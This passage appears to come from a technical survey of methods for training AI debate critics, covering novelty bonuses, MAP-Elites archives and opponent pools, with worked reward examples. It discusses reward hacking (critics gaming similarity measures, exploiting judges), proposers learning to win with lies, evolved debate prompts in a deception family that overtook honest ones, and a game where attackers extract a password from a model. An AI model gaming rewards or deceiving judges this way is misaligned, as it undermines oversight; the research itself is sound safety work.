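A memory is also harder to keep in debate than in maths training, where the same problem comes up repeatedly and the memory for it fills with comparable solutions. A critic responds to the answer the proposer has just written, which may never recur word for word. Comparing critiques within one group avoids this difficulty, but a longer memory would have to sort objections by type across many answers, as an archive does.

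### Adding the bonus or multiplying by it

In the example with the embedding scores, suppose the refutation wins all of the judge's votes, each rewording wins a quarter, and the irrelevant remark wins none. The table gives each critique's reward under three rules. The added bonus is 0.5 times the novelty score, and the multiplied reward is quality times novelty.

| Critique | Quality | Novelty | No bonus | Added bonus | Multiplied |
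|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six rewordings | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| Refutation | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Irrelevant remark | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average of the eight | | | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

All three rules favour the refutation. The irrelevant remark earns nothing under the multiplied rule, but under the added bonus it earns 0.45, more than an objection that won a quarter of the votes. That reward is also close to the group's average, so training hardly discourages the remark.

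When the refutation is rare, most groups will not contain it. If a seventh rewording replaces it in the example, the average reward under the added bonus drops to 0.32. The irrelevant remark's reward is then 0.13 above average, so training makes the remark more likely. Under the multiplied rule, every reward is between 0 and 0.025, so training barely changes the critic.

There is still a case for adding the novelty bonus to the reward instead of multiplying the two, because a new objection that fails may be close to the refutation, and only an added bonus rewards it. A multiplied bonus gives nothing to a critique that wins no votes, however promising it is, so it can do little to help a critic that has not yet found any refutation. Its main effect is to stop the critic from settling on one winning critique when several would win. The drawback of rewarding failed attempts is that a critique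 can be new in many more irrelevant ways than relevant ones.

Multiplying a critique's win rate by its novelty can also discourage the critic from using a refutation it already knows. Suppose seven of eight critiques are the same refutation and the eighth is a weak objection that wins a quarter of the votes. By the classifier's measure, each copy of the refutation has a novelty of 1/7 and earns 0.14, while the weak objection earns 0.25. In a large group, the two rewards are equal when the refutation makes up 80% of the critiques. The critic would therefore keep using the weak objection a fifth of the time, and the proposer would earn 0.15 on average for a false answer that should earn nothing. An entropy bonus also moves the equilibrium, but trainers can gradually reduce its weight, whereas a pure product has no weight to reduce.

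A compromise is to add the bonus only when the response is correct. Hu and colleagues do this, as do Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. In Punjwani and Goldblum's version, before a penalty for excessive length, a correct answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most −1, so the bonus can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

### Evidence from writing

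Li and colleagues call their multiplied reward DARLING. They first tested it on open-ended requests, training Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 user prompts with eight responses to each. A reward model, trained to rate responses, scored their quality. Of the experiments with results reported here, this one is closest to debate, where the reward also comes from a fallible judge.

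On a test of how many distinct responses a model gives, ordinary training cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 5.28 to 2.08, while its score with DARLING was 5.49. Quality was also higher with DARLING. With GPT-4o as judge, the model's responses beat a fixed set of reference responses 55.2% of the time after DARLING and 48.7% after ordinary training. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

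These results show that a diversity reward can keep text varied when the quality signal is noisy. They are weak evidence about whether it helps find rare refutations, because a writing prompt has many good responses, while a false answer may have only one refutation.

The same experiment also tested adding the two scores after putting them on a common scale. This version won 53.2% of comparisons and scored 5.23 on the variety test, both slightly below the multiplied version. On two other sets of prompts, the added version was ahead by 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points, well within the margins of error. The large gap in the worked example did not appear here. One likely reason is that a fluent model answering a request seldom writes something with no value at all, which is the case where the two rules differ. Li and colleagues prefer multiplication mainly because it leaves no weight to tune.

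They also stopped dividing each group's scores by their spread, a standard step in this kind of training. When the responses in a group have similar quality, that division magnifies the reward model's noise. Keeping the division lowered the variety score from 5.49 to 3.35. Trainers who use a judge's noisy votes as the reward would probably face the same problem.

### Evidence from maths

The maths experiments give better evidence about rare outputs because a program checks each answer and the researchers report pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy. The table gives averages over several test sets.

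| Work and method | Model | One attempt, ordinary → with reward | Many attempts, ordinary → with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, multiplied | Qwen3-4B | 23.4% → 26.9% | 53.4% → 61.0% (k = 128) |
| Song and colleagues, penalty for repeats | Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.9% → 41.2% | 58.0% → 59.4% (k = 32) |
| Hu and colleagues, bonus for correct answers only | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.1% → 51.1% | 66.4% → 70.6% (k = 16) |

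Li and colleagues saw the largest gain on the hardest of their four competitions, where pass@128 rose from 26.7% to 39.2%, a difference of fewer than four of the 30 problems. On the one large test set, with 675 problems, ordinary training left pass@128 slightly below the untrained model's (70.4% against 71.1%), and DARLING raised it to 74.4%.

Song and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, on two models and two training sets. By the end of training, the penalty for repeats had raised pass@32 by 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points in all four combinations. Much of this gain came from preventing a decline late in training. When each run is measured at its best point instead of its last, pass@32 is within about half a point of ordinary training in every combination, so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have done about as well on this measure.

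Their study found that ordinary training made a model's answers to questions it had never solved less varied than the starting model's. A model gets no update from such questions, but training on solved questions changed how it answered the others. The worry for debate is that a critic might narrow in the same way, losing objections to false answers it has never refuted by practising on those it can. The penalty for repeats partly offset the loss of variety. On unsolved questions, the model gave 5.4 different answers in eight attempts, compared with 4.8 after ordinary training.

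The experiment most relevant to rare refutations used 996 questions that the starting Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, so its success rate on a typical one was below about 0.6%. Song and colleagues report that both their count-based bonus and their penalty for repeats solved more of these questions during training than ordinary training, and that this advantage was larger than on easier questions. But training on this set did not meaningfully improve test scores under any method. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, since the checker grades only the final answer and the reward encourages the model to try new answers.

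Pass@k scores for up to 128 attempts mostly reflect problems that a model solves at least about once in a hundred attempts. They don't measure how novelty rewards affect the search for a refutation that appears once in a million critiques.

### Why novelty alone gives limited help

In Song and colleagues' simplified model, a learner chooses among a very large number of reasoning paths, each leading to one of a few final answers, and a fraction p of the paths lead to the right answer. If seeing one path fail teaches the learner nothing about the others, then in the worst case any algorithm, including one that counts answers, needs on the order of 1/p tries.

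The search gets shorter if the learner can generalise. Suppose that after seeing a wrong answer it can recognise some of the other paths leading to the same answer and avoid them. If these make up a fraction ρ of all paths, the expected number of tries to reach the right answer is at most

(1 − ρ) / p

If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the refutation, ruling out half of all paths cuts the expected number of tries from a million to 500,000, and ruling out 99.9% cuts it to 1,000. A novelty bonus should therefore help a critic find rare refutations to the extent that one failed objection lets it avoid a whole family of similar ones.

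Rewarding new critiques helps little in the debate over how many primes lie below a bound. Each of the 2^20 paths through the halvings ends at a different number, so ruling out one path doesn't rule out any others. A critic that never repeated a path would have an even chance of finding the false entry after about 524,000 debates, compared with about 727,000 for a critic choosing at random.

### Gaming the similarity measure

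A critic can earn the bonus by changing whatever the measure detects. Li and colleagues tried a simple measure of novelty, the share of a response's four-token sequences that appear in no other response in the group. The maths model learned to switch languages, or to add comments on the problem's difficulty after giving its answer. Its accuracy on single attempts was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% under ordinary training. A critic could similarly earn the bonus by adding a unique paragraph to its usual complaint.

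Measuring meaning instead of wording reduces this. In Hu and colleagues' full method, which also restarts some attempts from partial solutions, comparing attempts by their embeddings gave a pass@16 of 73.2%, while comparing them by four-token sequences gave 68.2%. The difference on single attempts was only 1 point. Punjwani and Goldblum found that variety in wording fell over successive rounds of their method even as accuracy improved, and concluded that variety in wording is not a useful target.

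Measures of meaning also make mistakes. Li and colleagues' classifier for open-ended writing agreed with human annotators on 78% of held-out pairs, and their classifier for maths agreed with another model's labels on 89%. The six rewordings in the example form 15 pairs. If a classifier were wrong about 22% of critique pairs, it would label about three of those 15 as different. Training would then push the critic towards the rewordings that the classifier mislabels.

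Song and colleagues left the tokens of the final answer out of the update so that a model had to change its reasoning to earn their bonus, rather than just write a different number at the end. If trainers counted the step a critic objects to, they could leave the step's label out of the update too.

### Endless trivial novelty

Even with an accurate measure of difference, a bonus will reward differences that don't matter. A long answer gives a critic hundreds of steps to object to, and each groundless objection counts as new the first time the critic makes it. Punjwani and Goldblum found that giving the bonus for all attempts made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward with what they call "novel garbage". They first tried to fix this by giving the bonus only for correct answers.

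Other remedies limit the bonus. *Count Counts* (2025) excludes irrelevant text, such as code in a maths solution where it can't be run, and caps the total bonus to prevent aimless exploration. Song and colleagues found that their plain count bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test scores. They suspected that repeated wrong answers were to blame, so they subtracted a constant from the bonus, which gave better results in most of their tests. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains reward if the model has given it fewer than four times and loses reward if the model has given it more than four times.

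Debate has no answer checker to decide which critiques deserve the bonus, so the judge's verdict would have to serve instead. A critique that exploited the judge in an unfamiliar way would then earn the full reward for winning plus the novelty bonus. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also has no program that can check the answers, and its reward comes from comparing responses in pairs. It adds a bonus for unusual internal representations with a weight of only 0.1. At that weight, the irrelevant remark in the example would earn 0.09 instead of 0.45, but the bonus for a genuinely new objection would shrink by the same factor.

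The bonus may also damage abilities that the main reward does not test. When Punjwani and Goldblum added such a bonus directly to maths training, the answers became more varied but slightly less accurate than after ordinary training. Scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions fell below those of the starting model. The bonus also tended to weaken the connection between a response's reasoning and its conclusion, which would matter a good deal for a critic, because a critique is useful for its reasoning.

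The main remedy is to explore with a separate model. One or more explorers train with the novelty bonus, and a filter keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 per round. A student model learns from these solutions and then trains without any bonus. With a budget of 300 updates, one round gave better results than ordinary training run for four times as long. Leaving out either the filter or the student's final training produced scores slightly below those of ordinary training on one competition.

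A debate version could let explorer critics search while the proposer trains only against the student critic. This would avoid most of the shift in equilibrium, since the student's reward contains no bonus. But the filter would have to identify the real refutations, and the judge's verdict is again the only general test for them.

### A reward that changes as memory fills

With a memory of past critiques, the same critique earns less each time the critic makes it. A refutation that earned a count bonus of 1 when it was new earns 0.1 after a hundred uses. If the bonus multiplies the judge's score, that refutation now earns less than a new objection that wins a quarter of the votes, so the critic has reason to drop it. The critic's reward for a given critique then changes during training, as does the proposer it argues against.

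Several methods limit the drift. With Hu and colleagues' short memory, an approach counts as new again once the model has stopped using it for a while. Punjwani and Goldblum measure novelty with a network that learns to predict a fixed random network's output from the model's internal activations, so familiar responses produce small errors. They reset both networks for every explorer and round, and lower the bonus weight from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

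*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) removes the drift by scoring novelty against a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. A correct solution gets a higher reward if the frozen model gives it a low probability, and this standard stays the same as the trained model changes. But an objection that was unusual at the start still counts as unusual after the critic has made it thousands of times, so the reward no longer discourages repetition.

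### Costs

Comparing critiques takes extra model calls. A classifier that compares every pair needs 28 comparisons for eight critiques and 2,016 for 64. Embeddings need one call per critique, and comparing them afterward takes little compute. Hu and colleagues used a small embedding model, and storing six embeddings per problem takes little memory. Separate explorers need more compute. In Punjwani and Goldblum's runs, the explorers used 200 of the 300 updates, so the final model received a third of the training steps, though the results justified it.

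A classifier for critiques would also need examples showing when two objections make the same point. Li and colleagues could reuse human judgements on 1,000 prompts for writing, but had to create new labels for maths.

Results also depend on the bonus weight. Hu and colleagues' full method reached a pass@16 of 73.2% at a weight of 1.0 but only 60.9% at 5.0, below the 65.2% it reached with no bonus. Song and colleagues used different weights for their two models and a different subtracted constant for each training set. In maths, a trainer can choose these values by checking accuracy on test problems, but a debate trainer has only the judge's verdicts unless the test set consists of answers with known errors.

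## Keeping an archive of strong critiques of different kinds

A novelty bonus preserves varied objections only while the critic keeps making them. An archive stores them outside the model, so they stay available after training has made them rare. It keeps the best critique found so far of each kind, and a new critique is compared only with others of its kind. Researchers call this quality-diversity search because it aims for a collection that is both strong and varied.

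None of the experiments described here used an archive to train a debater's weights. The closest one evolved the prompts given to debaters. The others come from creative writing, games and program search.

### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out the algorithm behind most of this work. The user chooses a score and a few descriptors, which are features along which solutions should differ. In their example of robot design, the score is speed and the descriptors are height, weight and energy use. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid of cells, and each cell holds at most one robot. After filling some cells with random designs, the algorithm repeats four steps:

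1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its occupant.
2. Change the copy at random.
3. Measure the new design's score and its descriptors, which determine its cell.
4. Store the design if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant. Otherwise discard it.

A tall, slow robot stays in the archive as long as no other robot of its height, weight and energy use is faster. Keeping it is useful because a changed copy can land in a different cell. A slow robot of one shape may be a few changes away from a fast robot of another shape, which a search that kept only the fastest robots would miss. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better results in each cell than searching each cell separately. They describe their own data as preliminary.

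Random changes to a piece of writing mostly produce gibberish, so when the entries are text, a language model makes the changes.

### A grid of critiques

Suppose the question is how much an employee can claim for a trip, and the proposer gives this false answer:

1. The travel policy pays an allowance "for each day of travel".
2. The trip ran from 3 to 7 March, which is five days.
3. At £40 a day, the allowance is £200.
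4. Four hotel nights at £90 cost £360.
5. The total claim is £560.

The policy's wording is "for each full day of travel". The employee left on the evening of 3 March and came back on the morning of 7 March, so only three days count and the correct total is £480.

The grid sorts critiques by the step they attack and the kind of flaw they allege, which can be a false premise, a miscalculation, a missing case or a misquotation. With five steps and four kinds of flaw, it has 20 cells. A critique's score is the number of the judge's eight votes that reject the answer. The judge can check quotations against the policy. After a few attempts, five cells are filled.

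| Step | Kind of flaw | Critique | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Miscalculation | 3 to 7 March is only four days | 0 |
| 2 | Missing case | The employee did not leave until the evening | 1 |
| 3 | False premise | The answer gives no source for the £40 rate | 3 |
| 4 | False premise | The hotel may have charged less | 2 |
| 5 | Miscalculation | The two amounts do not add up to £560 | 0 |

Best-of-N would keep only the complaint about the £40 rate. The complaint about the evening departure wins just one vote because the hour of departure makes no difference under the rule as the proposer quoted it. The archive keeps it because no other critique occupies its cell. When the algorithm selects it and prompts the model for an improved version, the model has to explain why the hour matters. It searches the policy for a reason, finds the word missing from the proposer's quotation, and writes that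 step 1 misquotes the rule. This new critique wins all eight votes and fills the empty cell for misquotations in step 1.

The benefit of keeping a weak critique depends on how much more likely a variation on it is to find the refutation than a fresh attempt. Suppose a variation on the departure complaint finds the refutation once in 20 tries, while a fresh attempt or a variation on any of the other four entries finds it once in 1,000. With five entries to choose from, each variation has about a 1.1% chance of success, so 64 variations have an even chance of finding the refutation, compared with 6% for best-of-64. If all 20 cells are full, the algorithm picks the useful entry less often, and the chance in 64 variations falls to 20%. A finer grid preserves more unusual critiques but leaves fewer variations for each one.

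An archive does not help if the score and descriptors don't distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones. In the debate about how many primes lie below a bound, every losing critic earns 0, so a grid sorted by the critic's first few choices would stay unchanged until some critic won.

### Ways to feed the archive into training

The simplest way to use the archive is to fine-tune the critic on its highest-scoring entries, which directly raises the probability of a refutation. Reinforcement learning can then raise it further. Trainers would need to select entries by score because many are weak, and a critic that imitated all of them would learn to make losing arguments. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses a related design, evolving a MAP-Elites archive of problems for a language model to train on. This is a precedent for the method but not evidence about critiques, because the archive holds problems to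 solve.

Trainers can also start a rollout from an archived critique. The critic sees the complaint about the evening departure, revises it, and is rewarded for the revised version, which gives the policy gradient a sample of the refutation to reinforce. But this trains the critic to find the refutation with the archived critique as a hint, and the critic may still not find it without one. Trainers could withdraw the hints gradually, or remove the hint from the successful example and add it to the data the critic learns to imitate.

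Using archived critiques as opponents for the proposer is harder, because a critique of one answer, such as a complaint about an evening departure, is useless against any other answer. The archive would have to store strategies instead, such as an instruction to check every quotation against its source. The proposer would then face a range of specialist critics, and no one would have to train a separate model for each. Suppose an archive holds 20 strategies and only one refutes a given lie. If the proposer faces one strategy at random, the lie loses one time in 20. If it faces all 20 and the most successful critique decides the outcome, the lie always loses, but a true answer has 20 chances of being wrongly rejected. If each strategy has an independent 5% chance of causing a wrong verdict, 64% of true answers would be rejected.

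### Evidence from writing, games and program search

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used language models for every part of MAP-Elites. One model wrote new texts from existing ones, and another judged their quality and assigned them to cells. They tested this on opinion pieces and on short stories sorted by genre and ending, with 2,000 iterations and five random seeds per method. The archive had a higher QD score, the sum of the best quality scores across all cells, than every baseline, including a search for quality alone.

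The archive's advantage was smaller on a version of the score based on human ratings, where it scored 0.772 and repeated sampling from a fixed prompt scored 0.767. Its average text quality was slightly lower, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.1. The other baselines did worse on both measures.

A poetry experiment with GPT-4 is more instructive for debate. Each method produced 200 poems, which were sorted into a grid of five genres and five tones. The archive's quality-diversity (QD) score was 130, compared with 76 for just asking for 200 poems. Bradley and colleagues then told the model which genre and tone to aim for, and the archive did about as well as a baseline that asked for a poem of a randomly chosen genre and tone. The archive beat this baseline only with an older version of GPT-4.

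The same shortcut applies to the travel claim. A trainer who has named 20 kinds of critique can ask the critic for one of each, and "look for a misquotation in step 1" would probably produce the refutation at once. An archive is worth the extra work only for refutations that a critic cannot write on request but can reach by improving a weaker critique.

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, tested archives in games between opponents. Their method, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, keeps one archive of strategies for each side, written as computer programs. A language model reads two opposing programs, the result of their match and some similar programs, and writes a new one. In a pursuit game, where a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower runner, each method generated 250 programs per side. Quality-Diversity Self-Play had the highest QD score, which combines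 the quality and diversity of the strategies found. When the best programs from each method played one another, the differences in their results were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the language model already knew good pursuit algorithms from its training data.

The second game was less familiar to the model. An attacker tried to get a language model to reveal a secret password protected by seven levels of defence. The archive method, a version that kept only one program per side, and a version that looked only for novelty all beat the first six levels. Asking the model for new attackers without showing it any results reliably beat only the first two. No method beat the seventh, which combined the guards of four earlier levels. The archives held attackers that specialised in beating each of these guards, but no attacker beat all four.

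This limitation would also affect refutations that need two separate insights. If the prompt shows four entries chosen at random from an archive of 20, two particular entries appear together only about 3% of the time. Quality-Diversity Self-Play shows the model similar programs, so two very different specialists are even less likely to appear together.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The archive grouped programs by how many processes they started and how much memory they covered. Programs evolved against a single fixed opponent collectively beat or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each one alone beat only about 28%. A set of specialists can therefore cover far more opponents than any one of its members, which supports using varied critics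 against a proposer.

Kumar and colleagues also ran the search in rounds, evolving each new program against all earlier champions. The programs became more general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. The archive preserved variety within a round, but the pressure to beat every past opponent favoured one general style.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, provide evidence against elaborate search. They compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs and selects parents for both quality and variety. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem to improve mathematical bounds on nine problems. Drawing independent samples from a language model and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sampling in rounds, and showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that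 ran successfully, did at least as well on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because the experiments were expensive.

The second baseline does not select programs by score, so it also builds on weak attempts. The result is therefore stronger evidence against complicated rules for selecting parents than against keeping weak entries. How researchers set up the problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one problem, a better formulation improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for all three methods. Similarly, letting a critic look up the travel policy might help it more than any grid would.

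### Evolving debate strategies

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Its system, DebateQD, starts with 35 short prompts that tell a debater how to argue, grouped into seven families of five, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Two copies of a Qwen 2.5 model argue for opposite answers to a reading-comprehension question, and a judge who cannot see the passage picks the winner. Each prompt receives an Elo rating based on its results, as in chess. In each of 20 generations, the system drops the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model writes variations on the rest.

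The baseline also produced 385 prompts in total with the same debate budget, but it generated them from fixed examples. DebateQD's evolved prompts had an average Elo of 544, compared with 412 for the baseline's, which corresponds to winning about 68% of debates against them. DebateQD's prompts were also more varied, with an average embedding distance of 0.366 compared with 0.296.

This is encouraging but indirect evidence for finding refutations, because the families are styles of persuasion and the experiment did not test whether varied prompts led debaters to point out different errors. The families also evolve separately, so the method lacks one of the main advantages of MAP-Elites, that a weak prompt in one family can become a strong prompt in another. The experiment also did not change the model's weights.

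In one of Reedi and colleagues' settings, the judge also answered correctly more often with prompts that had higher Elo ratings, with a correlation of 0.89. Including a seventh family of deliberately bad prompts probably strengthened that correlation. In another setting, the rationality family led for most of the run, but the deception family, whose starting prompts told debaters to lie and invent data, overtook it in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only training objective, because it can encourage deception.

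### Refutations that have no cell

A grid preserves only the kinds of difference that its designers thought of. Suppose every step of an answer about a travel claim is correct, but the answer does not address the question, which asked how much the employee is still owed after an advance payment. The flaw is not in any one step and does not clearly fit any of the four kinds. A model that has to label the critique might put it under step 5, missing case.

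If the critic writes the full refutation, it wins eight votes, so the grid will keep it unless its cell already holds a critique with eight votes, such as a judge exploit. The greater loss is of weaker critiques that could have been developed into the refutation. A vague remark that the answer seems to ignore the advance might win only one vote and lose its place to an unrelated complaint that won two, so the algorithm would discard it before trying variations of it. A proposer trained against the archive would also have an incentive to shift towards errors of this kind.

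Several groups have tried to learn descriptors or add them during the search. Bradley and colleagues began with a single axis for stories and added a second halfway through their 2,000 iterations. This scored much higher on the two-axis grid than keeping one axis throughout, and nearly as high as using both from the start. But the researchers already knew which axis to add. They suggest asking a language model to propose new axes, which would be a harder test.

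*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) has a language model write the descriptors for robot tasks. According to the paper, it is easy to get descriptors that look relevant but hard to tell which will also drive useful exploration without trying them. Its method therefore keeps several grids, and each new solution competes in all of them. For critiques, this would add labelling calls but no extra judge votes. The remark about the advance could lose its place in the grid of flaws but survive in a grid sorted by the part of the question each critique mentions.

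Quality-Diversity Self-Play drops the fixed axes. It computes an embedding for each new program, finds the most similar programs in the archive, and asks a language model whether the new one is really different. If so, the program enters the archive whatever its score. If not, it competes with its nearest neighbour. Under this rule, a new kind of critique could enter without a predefined category, but groundless new objections would enter as easily as promising ones. Dharna and colleagues call the method "dimensionless", but acknowledge that it can recognise only differences that the embedding model and the language model can represent. A refutation that both models confuse with a stock complaint would have to compete with it for a single place in the archive.

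*AutoQD* (2025) instead derives descriptors from behaviour, by measuring which situations each policy tends to reach and compressing the differences into a few numbers. Its experiments were in continuous control, such as simulated movement, but critiques have no equally clear record of situations visited.

### Errors in the score

Each cell keeps the critique with the highest score so far, which favours lucky scores. Suppose a weak critique wins each of the judge's votes with probability 1/4. It wins six or more of eight votes only 0.4% of the time, but if 100 such critiques compete for one cell, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them wins that many. If the algorithm never rescores an occupant that won six votes, a better critique that wins half of the votes on average has only a 3.5% chance of getting the seven needed to replace it.

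Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when language models designed systems for solving competition maths problems. The searches picked designs that scored well over three evaluations, but the scores dropped when the designs were evaluated again. All the selected designs did worse on the test set than a simple majority vote. In an archive of critiques, trainers could rescore a stored critique whenever a challenger's score comes close to its own, though this would require more judge votes.

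More votes do not correct a consistent bias. In Bradley and colleagues' study, the model's quality scores broadly agreed with human ratings, except among texts scoring between 0.995 and 1, where the correlation disappeared. MAP-Elites keeps the top scorer in each cell, so it tends to select from that range. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) tries to make a model's judgements steadier by splitting the task into explicit requirements. A judge of critiques could separately check whether the quotation is accurate and whether the alleged flaw changes the final answer.

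### Costs

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. When it is used to search for critiques, each iteration takes one call to write a variation, one to label it and, with eight votes, eight to judge it. A run of 2,000 iterations would take 20,000 calls for a single answer, compared with 72 for best-of-eight. Running a separate archive for every answer is therefore impractical in ordinary debate training.

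Sharing one archive of strategies across many answers spreads out the computation, but each strategy must then be scored over many debates. DebateQD's tournament format needs six rounds of 17 matches for 35 prompts, with four versions of each match, for a total of at least 408 debates per generation, or 8,160 over a run. Scores also go out of date as the proposer learns, and rescoring 20 strategies on 20 answers with eight votes each takes 3,200 votes every time.

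Mouret and Clune ran MAP-Elites in parallel by sending batches of evaluations to a computer cluster. Independent samples are even easier to run in parallel, because none depends on an earlier result. In Gideoni and colleagues' maths experiments, the simple baselines, which are easy to parallelize, took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

Training a low-compute model to predict scores can reduce the number of evaluations needed, as *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) does for engineering designs. Predictions for text and code are less reliable so far. Kumar and colleagues used the source code of Core War programs to predict how general they were, but the predictions explained only 46% of the variation in generality. When Bradley and colleagues replaced the language model's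 scores with embedding similarity, the search drifted towards texts that nearly repeated the description used for scoring, and people rated those texts lower.

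## Training against a population of opponents

A population stores whole opponents rather than the critiques kept in an archive. Trainers save earlier or specialised versions of the debaters, freeze their weights, and have the current debater argue against a selection of them and its latest copy. The proposer then loses reward for a falsehood if any critic in the pool can refute it, even if the newest critic cannot.

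The best evidence for the method comes from StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Debate trainers have so far used only parts of the method.

### Cycles in self-play

*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's blog post about its StarCraft-playing system, describes how an agent that plays only against itself can keep improving and still forget how to beat an earlier version. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that favours rock loses to one that learns paper, which loses to one that learns scissors, which loses to rock.

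The same can happen in the earlier example of a proposer that hides errors in either the algebra or the citations. Suppose a critique can cover only one of them, and the critic always refutes an error in the part it checks. A true answer gets the proposer an average reward of 0.8, because the judge sometimes wrongly rejects it. While the critic checks the algebra, a false citation gets a reward of 1. Training then leads the critic to check the citations instead, and the proposer to put its errors in the algebra. Some false answer always gets a higher reward than a true one, even though the critic has learned during training to refute both kinds of error.

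Fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951, breaks this cycle. Each player plays the best response to the average of its opponent's past play. If past critics checked algebra 60% of the time and citations 40%, a false citation earns 0.6 and an algebra error earns 0.4. An honest answer earns 0.8, so honesty is the proposer's best response. With neural networks, trainers approximate this by saving copies of the critic at intervals and drawing one at random for each debate.

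In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. But Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues point out two weaknesses in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the AlphaStar paper. The agent wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time, and a strong counter-strategy that is rare in the pool can have little effect on a uniform average. For example, if one critic in 50 can refute a lie, a debater who tells it loses only 2% of those debates.

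### Response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised fictitious play into an algorithm called policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a good response to a given set of opponents, and they used reinforcement learning for it. Applied to debate, the algorithm would run as follows:

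1. Start with a small pool of proposers and a small pool of critics.
2. Have every proposer debate every critic, and record the average rewards in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to assign each pool member a probability. Lanctot and colleagues call these probabilities a meta-strategy.
4. Train a new proposer against frozen critics drawn with those probabilities, and a new critic against frozen proposers in the same way.
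5. Add both to their pools, fill in the new entries of the table, and return to step 3.

Freezing the opponents makes step 4 an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the environment no longer changes while the new model learns. Several older methods differ only in how they choose the probabilities.

| Where the probability goes | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the opponent still in training | Simultaneous training of both players |
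| All on the newest frozen opponent | Iterated best response |
| Equally on every frozen opponent | Fictitious play |
| According to the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

Double oracle converges to an equilibrium in any finite two-player game if its responses are exact. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, it has to add every possible strategy first, so the guarantee is of little use in debate, where there are too many strategies to add. Double oracle can also leave a model unprepared for opponents that the equilibrium never uses. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every pool member a minimum probability of being chosen. If 20% of games are reserved for this and split evenly among ten opponents, each one appears in at least 2% of games.

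One reason for the algorithm is that agents trained together can overfit to each other. A critic that wins against the proposer it trained with may lose to one from a different run. Debate trainers could check for this by pairing proposers and critics from separate runs.

### A lie that beats every critic in the pool

Suppose the pool has one critic that checks arithmetic and another that objects to skipped steps. The proposer can give a true answer, a false answer with an arithmetic slip, or a false answer that misquotes a source. The table gives the proposer's reward against each critic, and the last column is for a critic that trainers add later.

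| Proposer's answer | Arithmetic critic | Skipped-steps critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Arithmetic slip | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Misquotation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The misquotation earns the proposer 0.9 against any mix of the first two critics, so it is the proposer's best reply. Trainers then freeze a proposer that always misquotes and train the new critic against it. Complaints about arithmetic or skipped steps now earn that critic only 0.1, while checking the quotation earns 0.9, so training no longer reinforces these stock complaints at the expense of the refutation. Once the new critic joins the pool with a one-third share, the misquotation and the arithmetic slip each earn 0.63 on average, while the true answer earns 0.8 and becomes the proposer's best reply.

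The new critic has this effect only if the proposer meets it often enough. The misquotation has a lower expected reward than the truth when the new critic takes part in more than one debate in eight. If critics are drawn uniformly from a pool of ten, it takes part in only one debate in ten, and lying still has a slightly higher expected reward.

Vinyals and colleagues deal with this problem by weighting opponents. Their method, prioritised fictitious self-play, has agent A face opponent B with probability

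f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over every candidate opponent C. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which gives more weight to opponents that often beat A and none to those that never do. The exponent p controls how sharply it concentrates on the hardest opponents. The next table applies the formula to a pool of nine ordinary critics and the new one, with the proposer's share of the votes as its chance of winning and a proposer that always misquotes.

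| Choice of critic | Debates against the new critic | Reward for the misquotation | Reward for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Weighted, p = 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Weighted, p = 2 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.80 |

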